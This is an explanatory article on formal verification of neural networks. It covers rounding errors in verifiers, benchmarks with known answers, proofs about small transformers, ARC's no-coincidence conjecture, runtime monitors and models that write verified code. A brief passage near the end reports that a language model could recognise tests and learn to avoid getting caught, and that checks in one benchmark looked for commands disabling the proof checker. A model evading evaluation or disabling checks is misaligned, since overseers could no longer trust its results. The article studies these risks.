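For a neuron with 784 inputs, if the absolute values of the input-weight products add up to 40, the allowance is about 0.002. The actual error is usually far smaller, so the allowance makes the bounds looser than they need to be. Some verifiers include it anyway. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that their tool remains sound for floating-point arithmetic. But the formula applies to ordinary sums of products, and one of the GPU implementations that Jia and Rinard tested uses the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges a convolution to make it faster and has larger rounding errors. They say that how well such allowances would work there still needs to be studied.

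### Tests with known answers

It is hard to tell how often a verifier is wrong, because nobody knows the right answers to most benchmark questions. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. But a false proof goes unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks with known answers.

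*SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network was trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and to be correct and robust almost everywhere else. Ordinary attacks find nothing, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports for a region containing one of the points is false. The networks include small transformers and convolutional networks, with three nonlinear functions. The benchmark exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

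The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Its creators know whether each puzzle has a solution, and therefore whether a counterexample exists. Manino and colleagues use 96 of these networks, half safe and half unsafe, to test software verifiers. Such networks are good for catching errors, but their weights come from puzzles rather than training, so success on them is weak evidence that a verifier will work on photograph classifiers.

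Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, worked in the other direction and built questions for which the right answer is "robust". One of their constructions starts with a layer like this:

1 + ReLU(0.2 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.8)

For x between 0.2 and 0.8, both ReLUs output 0 and the result is always 1. Any network that follows receives a constant input, so its output cannot change within that range, however large and complicated the network is. Another construction subtracts ReLU(s) from ReLU(s + 0.1). The difference is never negative, but if s lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −1.

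They ran five verifiers on 225 questions of this kind, with ten minutes for each:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Undecided | Could not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small errors a solver is set to allow. Some of the wrong answers occurred when they set the perturbation radius to 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network was robust.

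A false proof of robustness is more dangerous than a false report of fragility. The researchers found a source of false proofs when they tried the opposite kind of question, with a radius slightly too large for the network to be robust. Suppose a small change to a cat picture might make the network classify it as a dog or an ostrich. A correct verifier reports a proof only if it has ruled out both. Part of one popular verifier, which the researchers do not name, returned only the result of the last check, so it could find a counterexample for "dog", rule out "ostrich", and report that the classifier was robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

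Some of the known answers in this benchmark are less certain than others. For 31 of the 225 questions, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact radius with the same kind of optimisation that MIPVerify uses, and solvers for such problems normally work in floating point too. For another 22, they searched from 50 random starting points for an input that changes the network's answer and kept the question if they found none, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

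### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The yearly verification contest also counts wrong and unsupported answers. An answer is unsupported if the tool reports that a counterexample exists but doesn't provide a valid one. In 2025, tools gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers on the regular benchmarks, compared with about 13,000 correct ones. SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, gave 55 of the 62, NeuralSAT gave 5 and CORA gave 2.

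In the 2025 contest, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples broke the requirement on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice, as Kaulen and colleagues explain in the contest report. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the requirement on the organisers' machine. The second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

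| Tool | Wrong or unsupported, strict | Wrong or unsupported, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

All 433 additional wrong answers were claims of proof, because counting a near miss as a counterexample contradicts every tool that claimed to have proved the property. Excluding SobolBox, 51 of 6,432 proofs (about 0.8%) changed from right to wrong.

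A tolerance can also make a true property look false. The output of the tent network never exceeds 0.5, so the property p(x) ≤ 0.5000005 is true. But with a tolerance of a millionth, x = 0.5 would count as a counterexample, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. It counts against other tools only if it breaks the requirement, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of breaking the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule cannot settle the closest cases, because the organisers' own run is also rounded.

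Under the new rule, an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, CORA one, and α,β-CROWN one against more than 3,000 good answers. The true error rates could be higher, since the contest can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is to make verifiers output their proofs, so that a much simpler program can check them. For the tent network, a proof of p(x) ≤ 0.6 could list the four on/off combinations of the two ReLUs and show that an output above 0.6 leads to a contradiction in each. For example, if the first is on and the second is off, the output is x, so x would have to be above 0.6. But the second ReLU is off only if x is at most 0.5.

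In a larger network, the verifier would also record a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.1. The checker confirms that the list of cases is complete and adds up the multiplied inequalities in exact fractions. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker would detect a bug like the one with the dog and the ostrich because the "dog" case would have no valid entry.

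In 2022, Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs, but the proofs are still uncommon. Each proof needs an entry for every case that remains after splitting, so a search that ends with a million cases produces a million entries to store and check. The contest organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. A checked proof rules out mistakes caused by bugs or rounding in the verifier, but not those caused by rounding in the network itself, because the proof treats the network as a function of real numbers.

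### Verifying the code that runs

Engineers can account for a network's rounding by verifying the code that runs it, just as the seL4 team verified its C code. General-purpose tools for verifying C programs already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each one in advance. For some functions of one input, they could find it by trying all four billion or so 32-bit numbers.

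On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time. By comparison, verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic have answered questions about VGG-16, which is about 800 times as large as the largest network in this test. The tools' incomplete support for mathematical functions such as tanh seemed to be part of the difficulty, but supplying explicit code for these functions made no visible difference.

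Most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after Manino and colleagues had released an earlier version of their benchmark. For now, though, engineers have to choose between a proof about an idealised version of a large network and a proof about the actual code of a very small one.

### A precise question and a shared definition

Some wrong answers arise because people and tools interpret a specification differently. Until recently, the contest's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no precise grammar, and tools accepted incompatible versions of it. The language also had no way to indicate whether numbers were real or floating-point.

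In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define a new version with an exact grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for each specification. To confirm that the definitions are consistent, they also wrote them in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs. Anyone writing a specification must now declare a number type. Choosing "float32" makes the question about 32-bit arithmetic, while choosing "real" lets the tool ignore rounding, so the result may not hold for the running network.

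This makes the assumption visible, but it does not make a real-number proof any safer. The exact meaning still depends on ONNX, the standard file format for networks, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format has not announced a release date. Without that definition, a file can specify a convolution but leave the order of the additions open. Even so, the new language has spread quickly, and by 2026 every benchmark in the contest's regular track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

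TorchLean goes further by using a single definition of the network for both running and verifying it. George, Cruden and colleagues (*TORCHLEAN*, 2026) built it inside Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Engineers normally export a trained network to another format before verifying it, which can introduce small mismatches. For instance, the exported copy might treat the edges of a picture differently, and the verifier would then produce a valid proof about the wrong network.

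TorchLean uses the same description of a network to train, run and bound it. Outside verifiers such as those in the CROWN family can supply bounds, but Lean checks them before accepting them. Engineers can interpret the description with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. They have to write the network in Lean or import it, using only supported operations. The guarantee does not cover the fast GPU routines, which George and colleagues treat as unverified external code, much as the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

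### Network, tools or hardware?

The dog-and-ostrich bug was in the verifier, so the proofs it produced would have been just as false for a network carefully designed to be verifiable. Incompatible readings of a specification don't depend on the network's design either. Both are ordinary software faults, and suitable remedies are testing against known answers, checkable proofs and a precise specification language.

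Results differed between machines, but none of these cases involved a processor that was shown to be defective. Floating-point standards specify how a processor rounds each operation, but not the order in which a program adds a thousand numbers. Software libraries set that order for speed. Engineers could settle on one library, algorithm and processor and verify that exact combination, but they would give up some speed, and a new graphics card might require a new proof.

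Rounding is a problem in other software too. Manino and colleagues point out that errors in converting between number types have destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight, and its software was not a neural network. Deep networks make rounding harder to analyse because they perform so many operations in a row, but so do weather models.

Network designers can guard against rounding errors by requiring the correct label to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, provided that someone has worked out that error for the code in use. Jia and Rinard suggest another option, a quantized network, which computes with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total does not overflow, so the gap between the proof and the program largely disappears.

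That would be a design change for the sake of proof, and many engineers already quantize networks to save memory. But quantization creates a different problem for verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that those designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones, and rounding to whole numbers puts many small steps into a function that was smooth or made of straight pieces. The contest's traffic-sign classifiers, for which no tool found a proof, are an extreme case.

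## Transformers: proofs about toy models and the gap to language models

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Many of its layers compute the usual weighted sums and nonlinear functions. Others perform attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Attention makes verification harder, and people have so far proved properties only of transformers much smaller than the language models in use.

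### Products of two uncertain numbers

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each position: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much one position should draw on another, it multiplies the one's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

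softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key.

An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a layer of a ReLU network multiplies such numbers only by fixed weights. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. The best linear upper bounds on their product are q and k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a close bound and q is a loose one. At q = 0.1 and k = 0.9, the reverse is true. A verifier that uses one linear bound for the whole range will be far off in part of it. The same problem recurs when the layer multiplies the attention weights by the values, which also depend on the input.

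Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed was the first verifier for transformers. It always uses the same one of the two bounds, which in this example is q. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both, by writing the smaller of the two with a ReLU:

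min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

Verifiers can already handle a ReLU. Replacing it with a line of slope α gives the bound (1 − α)q + αk, a weighted average of q and k, and the verifier can search for the best α as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary networks.

### Robustness of text classifiers

Both papers study classifiers that label the opinion in a text as positive or negative. The property is again local robustness, but the distance is between embeddings instead of pictures. The classifier's output must stay the same when the embeddings of chosen words move by at most ε. If a synonym's embedding lies within that distance, the proof also covers replacing the word with the synonym. But most points in the region are not the embedding of any word, so a classifier can fail the test because of an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

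Liu and colleagues tried their method on ten models with 140 questions each. It gave more precise results than the method of Shi and colleagues on most questions, but took longer. One of the models was TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. TinyBERT's smaller published version has four layers and about 14.5 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the standard BERT. These are all encoders, which read a text and produce a label. A chatbot also writes text, by running the network once for each new token and adding the token to the input. A proof about a whole answer would have to cover this loop, and loops have been a serious problem even for aircraft controllers with a few hundred ReLUs.

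*Precise Verification of Transformers* says that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". Consistent with this, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists eight types of network that the September 2026 version of one established tool supports, and transformers are not among them. For networks that exact methods cannot handle, the tool offers guarantees based on sampling, which hold only with a certain probability.

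Changing the transformer can make it easier to analyse. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax also produces weights that add up to 1, but it is piecewise linear, so an optimisation program can represent it exactly and find the largest radius around an input within which the answer stays the same. They applied this to a lane-departure warning system and found that the transformers were not consistently more robust than ordinary networks.

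Researchers can also get a proof about language by leaving the transformer out. The verification contest's sentence classifiers, from the safeNLP benchmark, have a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the proofs about them do not cover the language model that does most of the processing.

### How hard the general problem is

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can always determine whether a transformer encoder, as theorists usually idealise it, accepts at least one input. A verifier has to solve the same problem to determine whether some input leads to a forbidden output.

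With fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, the problem becomes decidable, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard. That is worse than being NP-complete, because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is only conjectured for NP-complete problems.

Both results are about the worst case over all encoders. A deployed model also has a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens.

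### A proof that a transformer finds the largest number

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. A successful explanation might make a proof shorter, much as knowing the purpose of each function helped with seL4. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a transformer small enough to check every input.

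Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a transformer, from different starting weights, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each copy had one attention layer, no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy. Unlike a local robustness guarantee, such a bound covers all possible inputs.

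The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4 (nearly 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the sequence would multiply the cases by 64.

To find something shorter, they worked out what the networks do. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whichever number received the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 therefore gets about 53% of the weight and the three 40s share the rest, so the network narrowly picks 41. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

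One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention produces an average. To prove that the network is right about 12, 41, 30, 7, it is enough to check simpler sequences such as 12, 41, 12, 7 and 30, 41, 30, 7, because a mixture of 12 and 30 can cause no more error than the worse of the two. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations, but it establishes an accuracy of only 95.3%.

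Still shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. That causes the same trouble as in interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10y and another contributes z − 10y, where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but adding up the two separate minimums gives −10.1. The remedy is to move the part that depends only on y from one term to the other before taking minimums. In the experiment, this doubled the accuracy that the short proof could establish:

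| Proof | Operations | Unexplained numbers | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Parts treated separately, with the remedy | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Parts treated separately, without it | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The "unexplained numbers" are the ones someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. The first proof uses no explanation, so it has one unexplained number for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence.

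Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. Shorter proofs generally established less accuracy and depended more on understanding the network. They never managed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using lists of only 32 entries.

### Small errors that add up

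An explanation of a trained network is never exact. In these networks, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is about 600 times as strong as the next, but a proof still has to allow for the remainder. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks that fitted the pattern more closely.

Random errors tend to cancel. Ten thousand errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 1, but they would add up to 100 if they all had the same sign. A proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it shows that the signs are mixed, and the only way to show that may be to do the full calculation the proof was supposed to avoid.

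Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. They suspect that why such errors stay small in a deep network often has no short explanation. If so, the difficulty would get worse with every layer, and their transformer had only one. They suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs and argue about what typically happens.

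### Checking an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the same approach to settle a disagreement between two earlier groups of researchers about how certain networks work. These networks, which have one hidden layer and are not transformers, learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs.

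Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed and turned their explanation into a proof:

1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly. The copy is so symmetrical that checking a single pair shows how it behaves on all of them.
2. Calculate how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's.
3. Count the pairs for which the copy's lead for the right answer is larger than that distance. The real network must be right about these.

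They trained 100 networks, which were right about practically every pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every pair took 2.2 seconds. For 45 networks it established an accuracy of at least 95%, but for about half it established nothing. Many of the networks for which it failed did not fit the explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations failed for all 100.

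This makes failed proofs useful for research, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks in general. The result is less encouraging for someone who wants a guarantee, because an explanation that worked for one network often failed for another, even though all the networks had the same design and did the same small task nearly perfectly.

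### No formula for a truthful answer

There is no mathematical definition of a truthful or harmless answer to a question, as there is for the largest of four numbers or the combination of two rearrangements. A program could compare simple claims with a database, but people also ask for advice, summaries and opinions, and an answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Whether an explanation of how a poison works is harmful depends on who is asking and what they intend to do.

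Local robustness avoids the need to define a cat by starting from a picture that a person has labelled. This works less well for open-ended answers, because a small change to a question may rightly change the answer, and two differently worded answers may be equally good. Randomized smoothing has a similar difficulty because it relies on a vote among a fixed set of labels.

Some proposals would have engineers write a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification, then prove that the AI's actions are safe according to both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular Python testing library, objects that someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The talk mentions a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know enough to write that specification, let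 alone check it. Smith made a similar point about the early-warning system that did not allow for the moon, and the objection would apply to an AI of any design.

Engineers can specify narrower properties, such as that a model's output is valid computer code or never contains a certain password. They can also train a second network to judge answers and use its verdict as the specification. A proof would then show that the first network's answers pass the second network's check, but people would have to decide without a proof whether to trust that check.

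### Must a surprising network have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, starts from the observation that a trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights. ARC believes that something in the trained network's structure must explain this, and that an algorithm could use the explanation to predict how the network will behave.

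The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would be sure there was an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output.

A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The chance that none does is around 1 in 10^445. If none does in a particular circuit, ARC expects the circuit's structure to show why. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

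The conjecture says that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that

- every circuit with the surprising property has a reasonably short string that the checker accepts, and
- for 99% of random circuits, no such string exists.

"Reasonably short" means the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The checker may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property, so the string does not have to be a proof. If the checker were never allowed to make this error, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every unsolvable 3-SAT puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

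Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks. A random network's outputs for different inputs should then be nearly independent, so that a pattern in them is surprising. They show that this holds for very wide networks if the nonlinear function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its output is never negative, but a ReLU shifted down by about 0.4 does.

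### What would refute the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every fast checker fails, either because it accepts no short string for some circuits with the property or because it accepts strings for too many random circuits. A single circuit would not be enough, because a checker could list it as an exception. A refutation would also prove that NP and coNP are different, and therefore that P and NP are different, which is one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. So any refutation in the near future would probably have to rely on an unproved assumption. The conjecture may be no easier to prove. ARC suspects that, if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

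The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may be useless to human readers. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that only an algorithm would read it.

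In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that the explanations exist but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the researchers are currently working on small networks with random weights. They want to show that whenever random sampling can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well.

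Boiten's objection to the design of large networks is that their internal structure has no meaningful relation to their function. If ARC is right, the relation exists even though nobody put it there, and networks are opaque because people lack the tools to find it. Training might then be able to search for the explanation along with the weights. If ARC is wrong, some networks may work well for no reason that anyone could state briefly. That would strengthen the case for building systems from parts with a known purpose, since training that rewards only good results could easily produce a network that nobody could ever explain. Truthfulness would lack a specification in either case.

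### Transformers trained to be understandable

Engineers can also try to train transformers whose structure people can read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

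They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained was on average about 16 times smaller than the part left in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

Nine connections were enough for the quotation-mark task. One unit detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention layer later finds the position of the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Boiten says large networks lack this kind of description, in which the parts have purposes that a person can write down.

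The descriptions also helped to find mistakes. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long nested lists wrong. An ordinary model of similar ability made the same mistake. They checked the explanations by switching off units and observing what happened, which doesn't amount to a proof. But with fewer connections, less of the model has to be covered by worst-case assumptions in a proof, so combining sparse training with compact proofs seems worth trying.

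Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. By comparison, the changes that made seL4 provable slowed it very little. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without making the models less interpretable. They consider it infeasible to build interpretable models at the frontier of capability in this way, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3. Explaining the circuits is also slow. Each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, took a researcher about a day.

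*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that software can do part of this work. Using an automated method, it found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights have an individual meaning, far more than in ordinary models. Language models can therefore be designed to be easier to understand, but for now such models perform much worse. Nobody has shown whether this is a temporary limitation of the methods, as it was for kernels, or a permanent one.

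### What developers rely on instead of proofs

Nobody has proved that a leading language model of 2026 is safe, or even specified what such a proof would have to show. *Returning to ARC* describes how developers instead create situations in which a model can behave badly, penalise it when it does, and train it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. According to the post, most alignment research tries to influence what models learn from such training, to monitor and contain models that misbehave, or to detect problems through tests and partial explanations of the network. A commenter on the post replies that most of the effort goes into the training itself, including documents such as Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave.

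These methods have the usual weakness of testing, and a language model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Penalties could then teach it to avoid getting caught, and its test results would look the same as those of a model that had learned to behave well. The director of ARC guesses that there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if they could work in principle, developers may still apply them badly, according to the post.

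A growing use of formal proof is to have language models write ordinary programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. A checker can verify these proofs without any information about the model that wrote them.

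## Systems that prove the code and checks around the network

Engineers who cannot verify a network can sometimes design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on the network. They can let a small verified program override the network, accept its outputs only if they come with a proof, or use it only to write conventional software. The first design meets Boiten's condition for using neural networks as components.

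### A monitor that can take over

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs and switches to a simpler backup controller when necessary. Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, and the engine can increase it by at most 2. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most

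v² / 10

metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is 40 metres.

Every tenth of a second, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time in the worst case, where the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The car would then travel 2.01 metres, reach 20.2 metres per second and need another 40.80 metres to stop. If the obstacle is at least 42.81 metres away, the monitor leaves the network in control until the next check, and otherwise it brakes.

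A short proof shows that the car never hits the obstacle because it always has enough room to stop. It has enough room at the start. If the monitor leaves the network in control, there is still enough room a tenth of a second later, because the monitor has allowed for the worst case. If the monitor brakes, the stopping distance shrinks by at least a metre for every metre the car travels, so there is still enough room.

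This proof does not involve the network, so the network could be any size, and engineers could retrain it every day without repeating the proof. But the proof does depend on the brakes and the sensors. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. A monitor that always allowed for ice would make the car drive very slowly. If a second network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images and overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor will not brake.

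A monitor also needs a backup action that is known to be safe, such as stopping a car. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the proposed ACAS Xu hybrid falls back on the original table.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version for self-driving cars. The car must follow a full set of rules in the situations its designers planned for and a smaller set of core safety rules everywhere else. Monitors check whether the designers' assumptions, for example about the weather, still hold, and call on a backup system early if they do not. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safety for the whole car even though nobody can specify correct object detection. A rule against hitting anything requires no mathematical definition of a pedestrian, although the car still has to locate pedestrians.

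### A proof with every output

Where no simple backup exists, engineers can require a proof with each output and have a small trusted program check it. Suppose a network answers that 8,051 is not prime and supplies the factors 83 and 97. The program can confirm the answer by multiplying them, regardless of how the network found them. The network may fail to find any factors, but the check will reject any wrong answer.

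George Necula's 1998 thesis developed proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated requirement. A computer won't run the code if the proof is invalid. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this to physical devices. A drone or a DNA synthesizer would act only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the action complied with its rules. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker.

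The checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one may require a vast search. It would not matter how clever or untrustworthy the AI was, because even a superintelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

Some claims are much harder to check than a factorization. To show that a controller will always bring a drone back to a stable hover, an AI could supply a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the drone. If the number is lowest at the hover and keeps falling as the drone moves from any other state, the drone must settle there. But the check must cover every state in the region, and if the controller is a network, that requires verifying the network. The verification contest's stability proof for a simulated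 drone involved only a tiny network.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a conventional program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. People then run only the program, not the network. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, in which a model writes code from an informal description without a proof.

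Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the lowest digit first. The value of a list is its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, so the list 1, 1 stands for 3 and the list 1, 0, 1 stands for 5. If a and b contain only 0s and 1s, the result must also contain only 0s and 1s, and it must satisfy

value(result) = value(a) + value(b)

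The specification does not include a method for carrying digits, so the model has to devise one and prove that it always gives the right sum.

Bursuc and colleagues gave the tasks to nine language models. Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for a set on arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. An attempt succeeded if the checker accepted the program and its proof, and a separate script found no commands that switch the checker off or tell it to assume what it is supposed to prove. The models could not change the specification, but they could change their program to make the proof easier, much as the seL4 team changed its kernel.

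| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The higher figures are the ones in the paper's abstract, but someone with only one model would have got the lower ones.

The tools account for part of the difference between the languages. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the author adds hints where it gets stuck. In Lean, the author has to find the steps of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the main obstacle as syntax in Dafny and Verus and as search in Lean. Verus also requires a proof that numbers never become too large for the machine, whereas Dafny's integers can be any size. In Lean, the models solved only 7.6% of the 603 tasks that use a new feature of the language. Without those tasks,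 the overall rate for Lean would be about 33%.

A successful proof did not always establish what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order, which a program that returns an empty list would satisfy. *SkillForge* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a program passes the Dafny verifier and how often it is also equivalent to a reference program.

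The models in the vericoding test date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do. The trend on an older benchmark, DafnyBench, suggests rapid progress. DafnyBench supplies finished programs, and the model only has to add the hints for the proof. The best model solved 68% of these tasks in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% a year later. Bursuc and colleagues also give a figure of 96%, but it combines the results of several models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that later evaluations scored substantially higher than the original 68%, and says that stronger models and better search could still improve results in Lean a great deal.

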